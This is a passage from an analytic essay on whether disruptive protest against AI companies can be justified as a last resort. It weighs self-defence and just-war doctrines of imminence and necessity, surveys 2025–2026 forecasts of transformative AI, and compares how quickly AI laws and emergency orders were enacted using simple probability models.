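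Ferzan points out that the "immediately necessary" rule doesn't specify on which morning the captive may act. Robinson worried that it might force him to wait for his last chance, on the day of his execution. That would be harsh on a captive, who gains nothing by waiting because nobody is coming to help him. A protester may gain a good deal, since she can spend the time on lawful appeals. Suppose the window closes in 36 months and sit-ins would need 18 months to bring about a ban. She could then spend up to 18 months on lawful appeals first, though she would be wise to leave some margin. If the sit-ins would need all 36 months, she would have to start today, but a lawful campaign of the same length would also be fast enough. Lack of time excuses her from the lawful campaign only if it would finish too late and the sit-ins would not.

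### Defendants who never asked for help

Allhoff wants to abolish the imminence requirement. He regards imminence as a rough sign of necessity, because the further off an attack is, the more chances there are to prevent it in some other way. Even without the requirement, he thinks two of the three defendants he discusses at length who struck early should lose.

A Nebraska prisoner named Schroeder stabbed his cellmate in the night after the man had threatened to assault him while he slept. An Alaska fisherman named Ha shot a man who had attacked him and threatened to kill him the night before. Courts rejected their claims of self-defence because the danger was not imminent. Allhoff would reject them because Schroeder could have gone to the warden and Ha to the police. Schroeder had already asked for a transfer, which the prison had apparently ignored, and Ha argued that his poor English and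 cultural background made the police useless to him. Allhoff answers that both men still had to try these options.

Allhoff's hardest case is Judy Norman, who shot her husband while he slept after about twenty years of extreme abuse. She had tried to leave several times, but each time he found her and beat her. On the day of the killing, her mother called the sheriff's department, and nobody came. The North Carolina Supreme Court would not let a jury consider self-defence because a sleeping man posed no imminent threat. Allhoff is unsure that her claim should fail. Her failed attempts to escape make it much easier to believe that she had no way out, and the other two defendants had no comparable history.

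Allhoff insists that Schroeder should have asked again, which is stricter than anything in Rawls, who would let a history of ignored appeals count. But Schroeder stabbed a man, and it seems right to demand more proof of necessity for a stabbing than for a sit-in. The Model Penal Code similarly requires people away from their home or workplace to retreat before using deadly force if they know they can do so in complete safety, but generally doesn't require this before lesser force. The woman at the door could therefore claim a lighter burden of proof than Allhoff puts on Schroeder. She would still have to show some necessity, because her blockade partly affects couriers and receptionists who threaten nobody, whereas force in self-defence falls on the attacker.

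Ferzan thinks imminence marks the point at which someone has become an aggressor, and is not only a stand-in for necessity. In an example she takes from Larry Alexander, a man is having an affair with the wife of a friend who is jealous, armed and a quick shot, and he is sure the friend will kill him on finding out. Ferzan says the man may not kill the friend first, since the friend has not attacked, prepared to attack or even formed the intention. Allhoff would allow the killing if the man had no other way to survive, but doubts that this would ever be so, because he could move to another state or ask for police protection. Ferzan's objection is powerful against killing people for what they may do later, but much weaker against a peaceful sit-in, which kills nobody. A protester can therefore accept her view of self-defence and still hold that urgency affects whether a protest is a last resort.

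### Last resort in war

Theorists of war also have a last-resort rule, but Michael Walzer says no one can apply it literally. In a passage from *Arguing About War* quoted in the *Mises Review*, he says a literal reading would make war morally impossible because "we can never reach lastness", or never know that we have reached it. A government can always propose another conference or send another envoy. The rule makes sense only if it is about reasonable options, and on that reading the woman needs a reason for passing over any options that remain, but need not prove that there are none.

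Theorists also distinguish pre-emptive war, against an imminent attack, from preventive war, against a threat that may develop later. Allhoff's example of pre-emption is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in 1967, when Egypt had massed forces on the border. His example of prevention is Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Most contemporary theorists accept some pre-emptive wars, but far fewer accept preventive ones, because a distant threat may never materialise and there is more time to defuse it by means short of war.

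The protester with a three-year forecast is closer to the preventive case, and governments have defended preventive action in language much like hers. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 promised action against threats "before they are fully formed". In a later paper defending drone strikes on members of al-Qaeda, the Justice Department argued that imminence should include "the relevant window of opportunity". Allhoff objects that this makes the word meaningless. If the chance to act is about to disappear, the government can argue that action is necessary now, and it should do so openly without calling the attack imminent. Stop AI wrote in 2025 that the danger "might well be imminent", but its position would have been more defensible if it had said that time to prevent the danger was running out.

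Anyone who makes that claim openly has to show that nothing milder would work. Allhoff imagines a terrorist training camp that will disband tomorrow, after which its trainees will hide until they attack years later. A drone can destroy the camp tonight. He thinks the strike could be justified, but only because he has stipulated that diplomacy and police work will fail and that the trainees will not change their minds. Nobody can stipulate this about real events. The Bush administration defended its 2003 invasion of Iraq partly by arguing that if it waited, a defence against weapons of mass destruction would come too late, but it did not find the weapons. A mistaken sit-in does far less harm than a mistaken war, so protesters need less certainty than governments do, but they still need some evidence that milder options would fail.

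### Lawful options that are quick enough

A shortage of time changes which options count as alternatives, but the last-resort condition still applies. A protester who has good reason to think she has only three years left may rule out a five-year campaign for a statute, but she still has to use any lawful option that could work in that time.

"Quick" here has to mean quick to get a result. A protester can post a letter or begin a sit-in tonight and still wait years for either to change anything. Which lawful options she should compare with the sit-in depends on how she expects it to help. If she wants publicity, she has lawful ways to get it just as fast, as Guido Reichstadter did in 2025 and Elliot Callender in 2026 with their hunger strikes outside Anthropic. If she wants a government to act, she can ask it to use its fastest powers, such as an executive order or a special legislative session,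 before she concludes that government is too slow. If she wants to delay the company's work directly, fewer lawful options will do the same thing, so her case for a blockade is stronger, provided that the blockade would delay the work.

Whether useful lawful options remain also depends on who the protester is. Brownlee's rule against needlessly harsh means restricts corporate bosses, lobbyists and political insiders more than outsiders, because insiders have easier ways to be effective. A senior researcher at the company can refuse to work on the system, warn the board or resign in public, and a major donor can call a senator. A student with no contacts may have run out of useful lawful options while the researcher, with the same forecast, still has several.

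She also has to keep checking her lawful alternatives, because Brownlee asks that they be likely to remain futile. Similarly, under the Model Penal Code, people who lock up an attacker in self-defence must take all reasonable steps to release him as soon as they know they safely can. If a governor calls a special session on AI while the woman is sitting on the company's steps, she gains a fast lawful option. And if her forecast changes from three years to eight, the five-year campaign for a statute is no longer too slow, so she can't keep using its slowness to justify blocking the door.

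## How soon forecasters expect transformative AI

Anyone who plans a protest around an AI forecast should expect the forecast to change. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reported that its forecasters' median date for full automation of coding (the date by which they thought it as likely as not to have happened) had moved three to five years later since April. Eleven months later, the same group expected AI that could replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

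### The forecast for 2027

In the newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that what they call a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human research team without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks and so be able to automate all white-collar work.

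The group reached the 2027 date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", roughly its skill at choosing promising experiments, in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending reports from people who work in AI of how much it speeds them up gives mid-2028. Extending Anthropic's published figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027. The group also has a larger model that simulates AI speeding up its own development. When they kept only the simulated histories that matched the speed-up they believe is now under way, the median fell to February 2027.

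Agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks because they share inputs. Several rely on data from Anthropic or on estimates by people who work with AI, who may be too bullish. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) note in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the coding speedup from AI reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from a factor of 1.25 to 4 in seven months. A study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had found a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its numbers were too low.

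A simple model from the August update shows how much the choice matters. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up coding, subtracts one, and assumes the remainder doubles at a fixed interval. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, put the current factor at 2 and the doubling time at five months, and guessed that AI could replace all of a company's programmers once the factor reached 20. The remainder must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so AI would reach that point in spring 2028. If the true factor in August was 1.2, the remainder starts at 0.2 and the date moves to spring 2029. If the factor was 2 but the doubling time is three and a half months, the date is November 2027.

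In August, Brendan Halstead gave only a 60 per cent chance that AI would reach this coding milestone by January 2030, and 80 per cent by January 2035. Three months later, he and his colleagues expected AI to reach a more demanding milestone within about a year. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

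### What METR found at Anthropic

The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the extra speed. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

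The central figure comes from an index that combines many test scores. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the assessment, the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR's 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one ran from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, its estimates of the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

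Outsiders cannot check most of this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration shows up only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. But Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so it was probably not looking for confirmation of its own views. METR's assessment is good evidence that something changed at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that the change will continue until AI replaces the researchers.

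### Why a trend in task length is not a date

METR also publishes the best-known chart in AI forecasting. To make it, METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a given AI model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

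To get a date for transformative AI from this trend, a forecaster has to decide how long a task AI must be able to complete. If the doubling continues, the horizon will reach a working month (about 170 hours) in September 2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in October 2028. Reaching either would not by definition make AI transformative. AI Futures Project once based its coding forecast on time horizons, but wrote in August that it was unclear what horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be.

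Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check, so companies can train models on them by rewarding correct answers automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress might not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. METR added some harder-to-check tasks in November. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may not last.

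Transformer's *Against the METR graph* disputes what people who share the chart often imply, that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers. A model that finishes half of its 27-hour tasks still fails the other half, and in many jobs that failure rate would get a person fired. But forecasts that AI will improve itself only require it to be good at building AI, which is largely software work, so the trend supports those forecasts better than it supports predictions about lawyers or nurses.

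### What AI companies say about self-improvement

Anthropic cited its own work as evidence when it warned about recursive self-improvement in June 2026. It claimed that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its systems, up from low single digits before early 2025, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development.

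Anthropic's later statements were stronger. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". In the filing for its share sale, the company said that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code and that Anthropic "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a hostile account by a group that wants the work stopped, reports both Amodei's statement and the filing. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further in July, saying on a podcast that we are "in the singularity". Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026) rejects that claim.

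Critics suspect that these statements are a sales pitch. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker that he did not think Anthropic's call was genuine, and the company had filed confidentially for its share sale only days before the June warning. Anthropic does have a financial motive, since investors pay more for a company that seems close to a breakthrough. That doesn't make the statements false, though, and METR's estimate is in line with them.

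Figures on code output can overstate research progress, however. Anthropic reports that its engineers' code output rose about eightfold, while METR found that progress roughly doubled. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap suggests that writing code was only one of the constraints on research. Researchers still have to choose experiments, find the computing power for them and wait for the results.

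Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is months away. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a safety researcher credits the company for making a prediction at all, then explains why the prediction will probably be wrong.

### The case for slower change

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges the short forecasts by comparing the task lengths implied by METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's own figures on how AI performs in their internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the lengths implied by the chart were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The lengths implied by *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario (Kokotajlo and others, 2025), were more than 110 times as long as either company's.

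A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 18 months, on a curve that doubles every 3.6 months. If AI's performance in real work follows the same curve with a lag, the short forecasts are wrong by a year and a half. Naam's other finding is more damaging to them. OpenAI's internal task length grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. If that continues, the lag will keep getting longer, but four months of data from one company cannot show that the slower growth will continue.

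The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that change will be slower. They argue that AI is a "normal technology" and that laboratory inventions change society only as organisations learn to use them, which takes decades. METR's November results did not change Kapoor's mind. Newsroom America reports that he welcomed the more creative tests, said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work, and called for much more research.

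Kapoor and Narayanan could accept that AI will soon do most AI research and still expect the economy to change slowly. They disagree with the AI Futures Project partly about whether a company could build a dangerous system before the rest of the world had adopted much AI. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms is less reassuring if the danger comes from a system inside the company that built it rather than from widespread use.

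### How earlier forecasts have fared

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The year 2027 was the authors' modal forecast, meaning the single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later, though many readers took 2027 as the date by which they expected this to happen. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and every other year less may still think the event will probably happen after 2030.

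The group's dates then moved both ways. The shift of three to five years in December 2025 came mainly from a better model of how AI speeds up research, and little from disappointing AI systems. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April, Kokotajlo's median date for AI replacing a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates moved slightly earlier again in August, and much earlier in November. A campaigner who relied on this one group would have heard that she had years longer than she thought, and then, within twelve months, that she had almost no time.

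Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of developments. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. These results support short timelines, but they cover only steps towards transformative AI. Nobody can yet score forecasts of transformative AI itself, and people who predict the steps well may still be wrong about how many remain.

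Forecasts of even the intermediate steps are hard to grade, as Cotra's record shows. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she called her forecasts for software much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so the comparison is loose.

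### Different milestones and assumptions

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things. AI that can replace a company's programmers may still need people to decide what is worth researching, and AI that can replace the researchers too may still be unable to run a factory. Anthropic's "powerful AI" must be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, and Karnofsky's transformative AI must change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Someone could consistently expect the first of these in 2027 and the last in 2045.

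Headlines blur the differences between forecasts. Nine days after the AI Futures Project's November forecast, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) ran under a headline that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Superintelligence is a more advanced milestone than an AI that outperforms human researchers, and "may arrive" gives no probability.

Forecasters also differ in what they assume about government regulation. Since August, AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Another forecaster who agreed about the technology but thought regulation likely would publish a later date. The condition matters a good deal for protesters because the forecasts leave out the effect of any law that lawful campaigners might win, and so estimate how much time there is if they fail. If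 campaigners won even a partial limit on the computing power used for training, the forecast date would be later and they would have longer to win further limits.

### When the window closes

The woman at the company's door needs to know when it will be too late to prevent the harm. These forecasts don't give that date, which could come before transformative AI arrives. Lifland and colleagues want a pause before anyone builds a superhuman AI researcher, because they think companies are not on track to make one safe and would then use it to build its successors. They add that China could probably steal the method for training it, and perhaps the system itself. After a theft, a ban that covered only American companies would not contain the technology. On this view, the last good time to act comes while most people's lives are still much as they are now.

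The window for an effective ban could also close unnoticed. Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so a system that made a ban useless might exist for months before the public heard of it. Protesters can fairly say that they cannot wait for a visible sign. But for the same reason, they could not tell whether the window had already closed, in which case neither a blockade nor a petition would help.

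If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments will still have time to act long after powerful systems exist, because they can regulate each use as it spreads. Much of the law on industrial work came after the industrial revolution had begun. Britain was still able to regulate factories when it created its factory inspectorate in 1833, decades after the first cotton mills, though this came too late for many children who had worked in them.

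The time left to act also depends on what protesters demand. The chance to ban recursive self-improvement may pass early. But even after self-improving systems arrived, legislators could still act on jobs, water and money in politics, the issues that worried the students in OpenAI's Washington office.

To get from an arrival date to a window, the woman also has to guess how likely it is that nobody will be able to undo the damage by then. Suppose she gives a 60 per cent chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives by the end of 2027, and a 50 per cent chance that, if it does, nobody can undo the damage by then. Together these give a 30 per cent chance that the window closes this way by the end of 2027, to which she should add any chance that it closes without such a system. If she keeps the same timeline but lowers the second figure from 50 per cent to 10, the 30 per cent falls to 6.

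## Whether laws can arrive in time and whether protest is faster

Once the woman at the company's door has a rough idea of how long the window may stay open, she can compare it with the time a law takes. Legislative delay runs from the start of a push for a law until the law binds the companies concerned, since a company can ignore a signed law until its duties begin. The start is harder to date because few campaigns have a clear first day. Counting from the introduction of a bill gives a firm date but leaves out earlier lobbying.

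### Four AI laws

The table gives the dates for four laws on advanced AI, with the time since introduction in brackets.

| Law | Introduced | Signed | First duties apply | Last major duties, if later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 February 2025 (45 months) | 2 August 2028 (87 months) |
| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 (12 months) | – |
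| New York RAISE Act | 27 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 (21 months) | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | 3 February 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 (11 months) | 1 January 2028 (23 months) |

The European law took by far the longest. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, the member states' governments agreed their position in December 2022, Parliament agreed its own in June 2023, and negotiators reached a deal that December. The duties then took effect in stages, starting with bans on the most harmful uses in February 2025. The rules closest to the woman's fears, which cover general-purpose models that could pose a systemic risk, applied from August 2025. General-purpose AI first entered the text in the governments' position of December 2022, so those rules took about 32 months. That was possible because their supporters could add them to a bill already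 in progress.

Duties on "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved one group of duties to December 2027 and the other to August 2028, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the postponement came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Campaigners who had relied on the published timetable would have to wait at least 16 months longer.

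The postponement took eight months from proposal to entry into force, against 39 for the original Act. Legislators had a deadline they could not miss. They also used the bill to ban AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of people without their consent. The same institutions can evidently enact a new prohibition in well under a year if it is attached to urgent legislation.

California was faster. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the bill went from introduction to signature in under nine months, and it bound companies three months after that. But the push began with a stricter bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Companies were bound nearly 23 months after that first bill was introduced.

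SB 53 also became considerably weaker as it moved through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the concessions to opponents, which included dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly suspended procedural rules three times in the eight days before its vote, which reduced the scrutiny that lawful channels are supposed to provide. The committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions on the latest text.

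New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act quickly, but the later steps were slow. The state Senate passed the bill on 12 June 2025, 77 days after the date BillTrack50 (2025) gives for the bill's page. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that state procedure gave Governor Kathy Hochul until the end of the year to act. She signed it on 19 December, with changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

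Illinois moved fastest of all once its legislators turned to an existing bill. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an AI safety bill on 3 February 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), but it never reached a vote. On 11 May she filed an AI amendment to another bill, SB 315, which had begun as a technical change to a lending law. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that both houses passed the amended bill 18 days later, the House by 110 votes to none. SB 315 is dated January 2025, so counting from that date would overstate the delay by a year.

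### Where the time went

Legislative work took up surprisingly little of this time. Of the 645 days between the RAISE Act's introduction and its start date, the bill spent 77 in the legislature before the Senate vote, then 190 waiting for a signature. The remaining 378 days were a grace period for companies. In Illinois, more than half of the 332 days before the first duties took effect came after the governor had signed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year after those first duties.

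A legislature can shorten a grace period by changing one line of the bill. Companies need some time to write a safety framework or hire an auditor, but very little to avoid starting a banned project. The European bans applied 18 months before the Act's general start date. A ban on recursive self-improvement would therefore probably need less time between being signed and taking effect than these laws did, though it would almost certainly need more time to win a majority.

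Because of that difficulty, a table that includes only bills that passed makes lawful channels look better than they are. SB 1047 has no duration because it never became law. The three state laws rely mainly on disclosure, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits, and none of them stops a company from building a more capable system. Industry resistance was correspondingly mild. Anthropic supported SB 53, and Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists urged Illinois to follow the New York and California model. One to two years is a fair estimate for a modest state law with some industry support, but it is a poor guide to the time needed for a ban that every large AI company would fight.

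The protester does not have to wait for Congress. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws a de facto national standard, because the big developers operate in those states and nationwide.

### An order on a Friday evening

Governments can also act without passing a law. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *License to Model* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) mentions a 90-minute deadline. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from every customer within hours. Fable 5 had been public for only a few days.

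The department could move this quickly because it was probably using powers that Congress had already granted in 2018. The government did not publish its legal basis, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely one. Under the act, officials can privately inform a single company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation usually requires. Officials had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never so broadly against an AI model.

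The department also lifted the restrictions quickly, on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce kept the power to reimpose the restrictions. Their legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model remotely counts as an "export", and notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access.

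The order offers limited encouragement to someone who fears what a company will build next. It took two finished products off the market and shut out the company's own foreign employees. But according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it concerned access by foreign nationals, so American staff could go on training successors. The trigger was a reported way around Fable's safeguards, which, according to Rozenshtein, reportedly came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. A citizen with a petition cannot expect the same attention. The episode shows how long the government needs to act once it has decided to, but not how long the public would need to persuade it.

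### Emergency statutes

Legislatures have occasionally been almost as fast. The CARES Act, the main American relief law of the Covid-19 pandemic, took eight days. Senate Republicans introduced their version on 19 March 2020, the Senate passed a negotiated text 96–0 on 25 March, and two days later the House approved it and President Trump signed it. Like Edly-Allen in Illinois, the senators put their text into an unrelated bill that was already partway through Congress, a repeal of a tax on expensive health plans.

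That law mostly handed out money, and it is easier to agree on a payment than on a prohibition. Britain's Coronavirus Act is a closer comparison because it allowed ministers to ban gatherings and close premises. The government introduced it on the same day, 19 March 2020, and it became law on 25 March.

Both legislatures were responding to a disease that was already filling hospitals. AI protesters want a restriction on rich companies before the worst harm has happened, and the time to act could run out without any event that legislators would recognise as an emergency. The woman at the door would be unwise to count on eight days. Still, she can't say that legislatures always need years, as they do when members disagree or when nobody makes them decide.

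Most of the fast cases also built on earlier work. Export officials already had a statute, Illinois could copy two other states' laws, and the European ban on sexual images could be added to a bill already in progress. Campaigners can do some of this work in advance by drafting a short bill, finding sponsors and identifying another bill it could be attached to. If an alarming incident then occurs, legislators have something to vote on that week. So a year of lobbying that produces no law may still shorten the delay before a later one.

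### How much time a law needs

A simple model shows what these delays mean for a person who doesn't know when the window will close. Let *m* be the window's median length in years, so that it is as likely as not to close within *m* years. Assume also that it closes at a constant rate, so that every month it remains open carries the same risk. The chance that it is still open after *t* years is then

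2^(−t/m)

because the chance halves every *m* years. If the median is two years, the window has a 50 per cent chance of being open after two years and a 25 per cent chance after four.

Medians of two, five and fifteen years roughly cover the range from the AI Futures Project's recent forecasts to those of people who expect much slower change. The next table shows the formula's results for a one-year wait and for a law that takes two years to become binding.

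| Median length of window | Chance it closes in the first year | Chance a two-year law arrives in time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 29% | 50% |
| 5 years | 13% | 76% |
| 15 years | 4.5% | 91% |
| Equal credence in all three | 16% | 72% |

Even with a median timeline of two years, a law that takes two years is as likely as not to arrive in time. A law that takes 11 months, as the first part of Illinois's did, would have a 73 per cent chance. One that takes four years, which is closer to the European pace, would have only a 25 per cent chance, though this rises to 57 per cent with a median of five years. On these figures, it is reasonable to say that laws may well come too late if the window is short and the legislature slow, but the claim that they cannot arrive in time is false in every row.

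The middle column gives the risk that the window closes during a year spent on lawful means alone. A 29 per cent risk would be a powerful reason not to wait if a protest begun today were sure to work. Suppose instead that a protest campaign has a 10 per cent chance of getting a law adopted and that the law takes two years to bind. With a median of two years, a campaign that starts now has a 5 per cent chance of success, which is the 10 per cent chance of adoption multiplied by the 50 per cent chance that the window is still open. Starting a year later lowers the chance of success to 3.5 per cent, a loss of 1.5 percentage points. The loss is one point with a median of five years and 0.4 points with a median of fifteen.

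A loss of 1.5 points is not trivial to anyone who thinks everyone's life is at stake. But they should weigh it against what the year of lawful work might achieve, and that work needs only a small chance of success to make up for the loss.

The model's weakest assumption is that the rate is constant. Many forecasters think the danger is low for the next few months and then rises steeply as AI takes over more of AI research. If they are right, a law that becomes binding within a year has a better chance than the table shows, and one that takes three years may have a worse chance. The formula also treats the closing of the window as a single event, though the window for a complete ban may close long before the window for narrower rules.

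### The same clock for a blockade

Protesters who use a blockade to get a law passed still have to wait for the law. After the police clear the doorway, somebody has to draft a bill, two chambers have to pass it, a governor has to sign it, and the grace period has to run out.

Protesters can answer that disruption makes legislators act faster, perhaps by getting a bill out of committee or prompting a governor to call a special session. The model gives a rough idea of what the extra speed would be worth, leaving aside whether protesters are entitled to hurry everyone else's representatives. In the first two columns of figures below, the assumed chance that the law is adopted is 10 per cent. In the last, the blockade is assumed to save a year but anger enough people to cut that chance to 7 per cent.

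| Median length of window | Two-year delay | One-year delay | One-year delay, with backlash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5.0% | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| 5 years | 7.6% | 8.7% | 6.1% |
| 15 years | 9.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Saving a year helps a good deal when the window is short and hardly at all when it is long, so a campaign can tolerate more unpopularity when the window is short. With a median of two years, a blockade that saves a year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the chance of adoption by less than 29 per cent, so a fall from 10 per cent to 7 wipes out the gain. With a median of fifteen years, the reduction must be less than 4.5 per cent. These percentages match the column for a year's wait, because hurrying a law by a year is the reverse of waiting a year to begin.

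So short timelines support the protesters here. A person who believes little time is left can rationally accept more backlash in return for speed than a person who thinks there is plenty. She still has to show that the blockade would speed up the law, and a year is a large saving to expect. Nobody could have saved a year on the first part of the Illinois law, which took 11 months in all. In New York the largest savings would have come from an earlier signature and a shorter grace period, and a campaigner can ask for both in a letter.

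Winning more votes may matter more than winning them sooner. With a median of fifteen years, raising the chance of adoption from 10 per cent to 11 adds 0.9 points to the chance of success, twice as much as saving a year. With a median of two years, the chance of adoption would have to rise to about 14 per cent to match the effect of saving a year. A blockade that makes the public care about AI could win more votes or win them sooner, but so could a well-attended lawful march. The figures of 10 and 7 per cent are invented, and a protester who substitutes her own should estimate her blockade's chances as honestly as her petition's.

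Some protesters would be satisfied with an emergency order like the one in June. The government can issue such an order within a month of deciding to, and even with a median timeline of two years, there is a 97 per cent chance that the window will still be open a month from now. Delay is therefore little reason to prefer one method over another. The choice should depend on which method is more likely to persuade the officials who can issue the order, and lawful petitioners can ask for the same order.

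### What a blocked door delays

A blockade can also aim to slow the company directly, without waiting for a legislature. The effect is then immediate but lasts only hours. The students who occupied the lobby of OpenAI's Washington office in August 2026 stayed for two hours.

With the short median of two years, a law that takes two years and has a 10 per cent chance of adoption has a 5 per cent chance of success. On the generous assumption that a blockade stopped all of the AI industry's work for four hours and so kept the window open four hours longer, that chance would rise to about 5.0008 per cent. Holding up the work for a month of 160 working hours would take 80 complete two-hour shutdowns. If police arrested 13 people each time, as they did in Washington, there would be 1,040 arrests.

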